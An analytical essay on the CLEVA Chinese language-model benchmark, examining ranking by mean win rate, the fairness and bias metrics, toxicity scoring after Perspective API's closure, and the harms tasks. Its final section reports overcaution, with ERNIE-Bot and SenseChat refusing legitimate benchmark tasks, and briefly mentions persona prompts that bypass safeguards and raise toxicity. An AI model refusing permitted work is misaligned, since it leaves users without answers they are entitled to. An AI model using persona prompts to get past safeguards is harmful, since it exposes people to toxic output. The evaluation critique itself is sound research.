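In 2023, open models produced more diverse output than limited-access models, as measured by inter-distinct, the share of word sequences that are distinct. Li and colleagues call this output more "innovative" and suggest that safety concerns held back the limited-access models. Length may be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues note elsewhere that open models usually gave shorter answers, and longer texts repeat more word sequences, which usually lowers the score. For example, a model that writes 1,000 sequences, 800 of them distinct, scores 0.80, while one that writes 5,000, 3,000 of them distinct, scores 0.60. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much of the difference remains.

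### Mean win rate

HELM and CLEVA rank models by mean win rate because, as Liang and colleagues pointed out when they introduced HELM, one model rarely beats another on every score. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over tasks. CLEVA calculates it separately for each metric. The mean win rate depends only on the order of the models on each task, so it can combine BLEU, accuracy and bits per byte without converting them to a common scale.

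The drawback of ranking models by win rate is that the result depends on which other models are in the test. Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks, and model B scores 80 and 62. Each wins one task, so they tie. If model C is added with scores of 85 and 10, A moves ahead of B. If model D is added instead, with scores of 10 and 61, B moves ahead of A.

| Models in the test | A's win rates | A's mean | B's win rates | B's mean |
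|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| A, B and D | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 |

A ranks above B if C is added, but below B if D is added instead, even though neither A nor B has changed. CLEVA tested many models related to BLOOM or LLaMA. If models in one of these families have similar scores on a task, a model that scores slightly higher than all of them gets several wins at once.

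Mean win rate also ignores margins, so A's ten-point lead on the first task counts the same as B's two-point lead on the second. This matters for CLEVA's generation tasks, where most models scored so close together that a slight change in scores could reorder many of them.

Liang, Mai and colleagues kept mean win rate in HELM Lite, while noting that it can't be interpreted without knowing the full set of models. Stanford CRFM switched to mean score in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, a set of five English tests, because mean win rate depends on the models in the comparison and small differences in scores can reverse the order. Newer leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also rank models by mean score.

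A mean score fixes the problem in the table, since A averages 75 and B averages 71 whatever other models are present. But it gives more influence to tasks whose scores are more spread out. On HELM Long Context, another 2025 leaderboard with five tests, summarization scores ran only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one set of questions ran from 0.35 to 0.70. Differences in summarization can therefore change a model's mean by about 0.013, and differences on the questions can change it by 0.07. The imbalance could be worse in CLEVA because its metrics use different units.

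*Position* (2026) shows that there are alternatives to the mean even when scores share a scale. It ranked the 54 models on HELM Lite by their weakest result instead of their mean, and the two top fives had no model in common. On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on olympiad mathematics.

Mean win rate appears harder to rig by training on test questions than the mean score, which matters because contamination is a concern for CLEVA. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) noted that HELM's mean win rate is closely related to the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. Using HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU, a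 set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they found a median of 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the mean score. The calculation assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score there and no losses elsewhere, so actual cheating would be harder under either rule.

### The ranking in 2023

GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate on accuracy. Other limited-access models followed, well ahead of the open ones. Baidu's ERNIE-Bot placed lower than it might have because it refused to answer about four tasks. The open models lagged mainly on reasoning and knowledge.

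Some small instruction-tuned models beat much larger untuned ones. Li and colleagues cite the tuned InternLM-104B's large lead over the untuned BLOOM-176B as evidence that tuning helps. Those two models also differ in developers and training data, so comparing BLOOM with BLOOMZ, its tuned version, would better isolate the effect of tuning.

Most of the top models were English-focused, although InternLM-104B matched or beat the best of them on some tasks. The English-focused models also had fewer weaknesses. Li and colleagues caution that they chose mainly well-known English-focused models but Chinese models of widely varying quality. The ranking is now out of date. By March 2025, DeepSeek v3, an open Chinese model, ranked third of 22 on HELM Capabilities, with a mean score of 0.665 against the leader's 0.679.

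The 16-billion-parameter MOSS beat GPT-4, InternLM-104B and LLaMA-65B on instruction following. In one item, the model must treat "+" as the digit 1 and give the first digit of 6+1. The correct answer is 6, but a model that does the sum outputs 7. Li and colleagues describe the result as a possible case of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. They took the items from a collection built to find such cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well large models follow ordinary instructions.

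### Empty cells and the two added metrics

CLEVA's grid of 31 tasks and nine metrics has 279 cells, but many are empty. As in HELM, an answer that is only an option letter contains no text to score for bias, toxicity, diversity or privacy. Li and colleagues give text classification as an example. Judging by their task descriptions, 14 tasks ask for an option, a label or a yes or no. In language modelling, the model only assigns probabilities to existing text. If all 15 tasks lack those four metrics, 60 cells are empty, or about 22% of the grid, and a model's diversity score comes from about half the tasks that determine its accuracy ranking.

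Li and colleagues justify adding diversity and privacy to HELM's metrics by showing that accuracy predicts neither well. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated with diversity at 0.30 and with privacy at −0.10, so a linear relationship with accuracy explains 9% of the variation in diversity and 1% in privacy.

The low correlations show that the added metrics don't duplicate accuracy, but random numbers would also correlate weakly with accuracy. For privacy, one would also expect a correlation near zero when almost every score is low and there is little variation to explain. To justify a separate diversity metric, Li and colleagues would need to show that it measures something users value, for example by checking whether readers also find the high-scoring answers more varied.

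The diversity correlation also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a strong model is likely to write diverse text. The open models were less accurate overall but had more diverse output. Each point in the correlation is one model on one task, so if tasks with high accuracy scores also invite more varied answers, the overall correlation can be positive even if the weaker models write more varied text on every task. Calculating the correlation separately within each task would show whether stronger models write more diverse text.

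## How far the scores reach fairness, bias, toxicity and privacy

CLEVA tests for harm in three ways. It alters a question in a socially relevant way and checks whether the model still answers correctly, inspects the text the model writes, and asks the model to recognize harmful text that someone else wrote. The results need not agree, since a model that labels every insult correctly might still insult people in its own writing.

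### Script, dialect, names and gender

CLEVA's fairness metric uses four alterations:

- It converts the question and the reference answer from simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, to the traditional characters of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.
- It translates the question and the reference from Mandarin to Cantonese.
- It replaces a Chinese name with another one, with a probability of 0.5.
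- It swaps gender terms, such as "grandfather" for "grandmother", with a probability of 0.5.

The fairness score, like the robustness score, is worst-case accuracy. Most models ranked differently on fairness than on accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that many had seen little traditional Chinese in training. If so, the score reflects a real disadvantage for people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but it may reflect little about gender. Because one score covers several alterations, a drop from 0.70 to 0.55 could come entirely from the change to traditional characters. A separate score for each of the four alterations would show which group a model serves badly.

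The scoring may exaggerate the effect of the script. In traditional characters, the reference answer to the magnesium oxide question becomes 白色疏鬆粉末. A model that replies in simplified characters writes 松 instead of 鬆 and fails an exact match, even if it understands the question and knows the answer. The simplified characters might still annoy a reader in Taipei.

CLEVA's name alteration reveals less about how a model treats social groups than HELM's does. Liang and colleagues replaced names associated with one race or gender with names associated with another. CLEVA substitutes any "feasible Chinese name", so the new name need not suggest a different group. The substitution can also change the right answer. One of CLEVA's fact-checking items is the claim that Huang Xiaoming and Zhou Dongyu won best actor and best actress at the 33rd Golden Rooster Awards, and the reference answer is "true".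 The claim would be false with another actor's name. Li and colleagues don't say whether they exclude such items.

Making each substitution with a probability of 0.5 also understates any disparity. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but would get ten of those wrong if the names changed. Changing every name gives a worst-case accuracy of 0.70, while changing about half gives about 0.75. Liang and colleagues made their substitutions wherever they could because they preferred to overestimate disparities.

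HELM also has a more direct check, which compares a model's performance across groups when a dataset records who wrote or spoke each text. For example, it compares performance on tweets that a statistical model associates with African American or white users. Liang and colleagues point out that altering one group's text can't reproduce every way another group's text differs.

### Converted Cantonese and written Cantonese

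That limitation matters most for Cantonese. CLEVA uses fixed rules to replace Mandarin phrases with Cantonese ones, then converts the characters to traditional script. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves "ample room for improvement".

Better rules would solve only part of the problem. According to *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people in Hong Kong write formal texts in a Chinese that resembles Mandarin and use written Cantonese mostly for texting and social media. Few people would therefore write a school exam question in Cantonese. Formal vocabulary also differs by region. A taxi is 出租車 in mainland China, 計程車 in Taiwan and 的士 in Hong Kong, so converting only the characters leaves the mainland word in place.

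Cheng and colleagues tested 23 models on 14,042 English exam questions and on machine translations of them into Cantonese. The models scored 7.46 percentage points lower on average in Cantonese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 3.5 points and the small Llama 3.1 8B dropped 12.6, though translation errors may account for some of the decline. The team also wrote new questions about life in Hong Kong, which exposed a gap that translating questions about mainland China into Cantonese would not have. When asked where the Demae Itcho noodles sold in Hong Kong come from, 94% of the people tested answered correctly, but only two of the models did.

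CLEVA's developers have since built a separate test, CLEVA-Cantonese, which the Chinese University of Hong Kong launched on 30 October 2025 (CUHK, 2025). It uses current material from partners such as Phoenix TV and covers slang, Jyutping (a system for spelling Cantonese in Latin letters) and switching between languages. In the first round of testing, even the latest models had trouble with grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary.

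Native Cantonese text is better evidence than converted text of how well a model serves Cantonese speakers, but its scores are harder to compare with Mandarin scores. A converted question has the same content as the original, so a lower score suggests that the language or the conversion caused the drop. With native text, if a model scores 0.80 on Mandarin news and 0.65 on Cantonese television, the Cantonese questions may just be harder. Measuring the disparity would require a Mandarin and a Cantonese version of each question, each written by a native speaker.

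### Counting men and women

Liang and colleagues define fairness as a matter of accuracy across groups and bias as a matter of what the model writes. CLEVA takes two bias measures from HELM. *Demographic representation* compares how often a model's text mentions each group with an equal split:

Bias = ½ × Σ |pᵍ − 1/k|

Here pᵍ is group g's share of all the group terms in the text, and k is the number of groups. Suppose a model's answers contain 80 male terms, such as "he" and "father", and 20 female ones. The bias is then ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.30. An equal split scores 0, and text that mentions only one gender scores 0.5.

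*Stereotypical association* applies the same formula to the terms that occur near each profession or adjective, then averages the results. If "mathematician" occurs with three male terms and one female term, its score is 0.25.

A model can mention men and women equally often and still stereotype them. Suppose it uses 50 male and 50 female terms, but every engineer is a man and every nurse is a woman. Its representation score is a perfect 0, while its association score over those two professions is 0.5, the worst possible. Neither measure accounts for how the text describes people. A model that calls women and men engineers equally often, but describes only the women as incompetent, can still get an association score of 0 for professions.

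An unequal split can also be right, as when a faithful summary of an article about a men's football team mentions mostly men. Liang and colleagues note that an evaluator could compare the text with a reference other than an equal split. Chinese writers also use the pronoun 他 ("he") for a person of unknown sex, so counting it as male can overstate the imbalance.

In the 2023 test, GPT-4 and other models that led on most metrics came near the bottom on gender bias, while most open models did well. Li and colleagues suggest that the open models' shorter answers carried less risk of bias. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the measure uses the shares of male and female terms, not their number. A model that writes twice as much in the same 80:20 ratio still scores 0.30. Short answers tend to score worse by chance: a perfectly balanced model would average 0.25 with only two gender terms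 in its text and about 0.04 with 100. Length could explain the ranking if CLEVA counts text without gender terms as unbiased, since a model that never mentioned anyone would then get a perfect score.

The source material may better explain the bias. Bias was strongest in data-to-text generation, summarization and dialogue, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the datasets. If a capable model keeps the people mentioned in its source, it also keeps any imbalance among them. Measuring bias in the reference answers the same way would show how much of the imbalance is necessary for a good answer.

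### Toxic text and personal information

CLEVA measures toxicity by sending each of the model's answers to Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a score between 0 and 1. The *toxic fraction* is the share of answers that score at least 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99.

The privacy measure, *PII_match*, is the share of answers in which Microsoft's Azure service detects at least one piece of personally identifiable information (PII), such as a phone number. It doesn't measure how much PII each answer contains.

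Almost all the models had low values on the toxicity and privacy measures, so Li and colleagues left both out of the overall ranking. Low values are reassuring about ordinary use, but a request to summarize a news story is unlikely to elicit abusive text. Liang and colleagues also found very little toxic text in HELM's core tasks, so they added tests in which the model continues sentences from the web, including toxic ones, but CLEVA has no equivalent tests.

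Dialogue was the exception for privacy, because the users in that dataset ask for contact details. A model that supplies a phone number raises its PII_match by doing what the user asked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high value in dialogue is ambiguous, since the model may be helping or inventing the details. PII_match also treats a business's public number the same as a private person's, and a number from the prompt the same as one memorized in training. Trying to extract personal data with adversarial prompts would test privacy more directly. Li and colleagues cite such research, but CLEVA so far only detects PII in ordinary answers.

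### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to calculate the toxic fraction for a new model in the original way, for either CLEVA or HELM. HELM is in maintenance mode and depends on volunteers for any replacement for the API.

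Scores from different years were already hard to compare. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw retrained the model behind the API without giving users version numbers. It cites an experiment by Pozzobon and colleagues, who used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models on HELM's toxicity test. A model with a toxic fraction of 0.02 is therefore not necessarily less toxic than one that scored 0.04 a year earlier.

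Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. In CLEVA, this would favour models that write long answers, because any abuse after that point would not be scored.

There is little evidence on how well Perspective API works in Chinese. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) compared Perspective's scores for English prompts with those for machine translations into traditional Chinese, and concluded that translation was a reliable way to build a Chinese toxicity dataset. The comparison shows some consistency between the two languages, but not whether Chinese readers would agree with the scores. It also can't cover insults that depend on Chinese wordplay, since the prompts were originally in English. Scores can also differ between languages, as in a case Hartmann and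 colleagues cite, where an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a study of social media bots, was more cautious about Perspective API, which it described as optimized mainly for English. It rechecked Chinese text with a classifier trained on COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language, and reviewed large disagreements by hand. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) preferred Perspective API to the COLD classifier because the API gives a graded score, while the classifier only labels text as offensive or not. That objection would matter less for CLEVA, which reduces the graded score to a yes or no.

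To preserve some continuity, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a new detector can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive can't score a new model's answers, though. To compare old and new models, an evaluator would have to run one new detector on both sets of answers, which is possible only if someone saved the old ones, and Liang and colleagues released the answers from HELM.

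The alternatives to Perspective API also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, covers seven languages but not Chinese. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective API did. Researchers have also begun to use general language models as detectors. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), on toxicity in game communities, uses GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 alongside Perspective API and the COLD classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores. For CLEVA, a fixed version of the COLD classifier, checked against Chinese readers' judgements, would be a reasonable start.

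### Recognizing harm and producing it

CLEVA's four harms tasks are separate from these metrics. In three of the tasks, the model classifies text, whereas HELM's targeted evaluations of the same risks examine what the model itself writes or chooses.

| Task | HELM | CLEVA | C2LEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | continue a prompt without toxic text | say whether a sentence is toxic | none |
| Bias | answer questions that invite a stereotype | say whether a text is biased | none |
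| Disinformation | write misleading headlines and divisive posts | say whether a statement is true | write headlines or claims for a false thesis |
| Copyright | continue a book or program | continue a book or program | continue a book |

CLEVA takes its toxicity items from COLD and scores them by accuracy. It takes its bias items from CDial-Bias, which covers race, gender, region and occupation, and scores them by micro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Regional prejudice is a useful addition because CLEVA's measures of generated text count only gender and race terms.

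Some questions in HELM's bias test describe two people from different social groups but don't give enough information to tell which of them did something. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps choosing the person who fits a stereotype shows bias in its own decisions. A model could fail this test and still do well on CDial-Bias, which tests whether it can recognize biased remarks.

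Detecting toxicity and bias also requires a model to understand what it reads. Across the 23 models, scores on these tasks correlated above 0.6 with coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and cultural knowledge, and above 0.5 with commonsense reasoning. Li and colleagues explain that a model needs these skills to notice harmful content when it is implicit. The correlations could also arise because generally stronger models do better at all of these tasks. In either case, a high detection score partly reflects comprehension and is weak evidence that the model itself is harmless.

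The change is greatest for disinformation, where HELM tests how useful a model would be to a propagandist. HELM gives the model one of 87 theses about COVID-19 or climate change, such as "COVID-19 is a man-made disease", and asks for headlines that support it. Another 11 prompts ask for posts that set social groups against each other or urge a religious group to vote a certain way.

Li and colleagues found such tasks poorly developed in Chinese, so CLEVA uses fact-checking items from the CHEF dataset instead. A model that doesn't know who won a film award fails the item, even though not knowing this doesn't deceive anyone. A model that knows the facts well might write more convincing falsehoods.

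C2LEVA returns to HELM's approach. Li, Wong and colleagues collect rumours from fact-checking sites, match them with theses such as "vaccines are harmful", and ask the model to write supporting headlines in Chinese or supporting claims in English. People rate the results because no established automatic measure exists. This tests the risk much more directly, but human ratings cost more, and two groups of raters may disagree.

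Copyright is the only harms task in which CLEVA directly tests the model's own output. One measure divides the length of the longest sequence that the continuation shares with the original by the length of the prompt, so a shared sequence of 40 characters after a 100-character prompt scores 0.40. Another counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Liang and colleagues warned that their version, which took only one continuation per prompt, might miss text that a model would reproduce on another attempt. They also stressed that overlap doesn't measure legal risk by itself, since the law may permit some copying.

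### When a refusal is a failure

Some datasets triggered ERNIE-Bot's safety measures, so it gave refusals on about four tasks, which lowered its rank. For example, a model that beat 60% of the others on 27 tasks and none on the remaining four would have a mean win rate of 27 × 0.60 / 31, or about 0.52, instead of 0.60.

Whether it is fair to penalize a refusal depends on the request. A moderator who asks whether a comment is offensive needs an answer, so a refusal is a failure even though the comment is unpleasant. But many developers would want a model to refuse to write a headline claiming that vaccines are harmful. Li and colleagues don't name the four tasks, but nearly all of CLEVA's tasks are legitimate requests, so most refusals probably should count against the model.

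A user still learns something different from a refusal than from a wrong answer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 0.72 overall and 0.90 on the questions it answered. A user who can send the other 20 questions to a person may prefer it to a model that answers all 100 and gets 75 right. Reporting the refusal rate beside the accuracy would let users make that choice. The issue extends beyond ERNIE-Bot, as SenseTime's SenseChat refused a whole subset of the Hong Kong cultural questions when Cheng and colleagues tested it.

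CLEVA doesn't test for the opposite failure, in which a model complies with a request it should refuse. Apart from the copyright prompts, none of its tasks resemble a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. A model could recognize offensive comments, write politely and reveal no personal data, and still give clear instructions for making a poison. CLEVA also doesn't test whether prompts can bypass a model's safeguards. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* examines one such method, assigning the model a persona, and looks at how its replies about different social groups change. The paper cites an earlier study of ChatGPT in which assigned personas made the output up to six times as toxic as the default.
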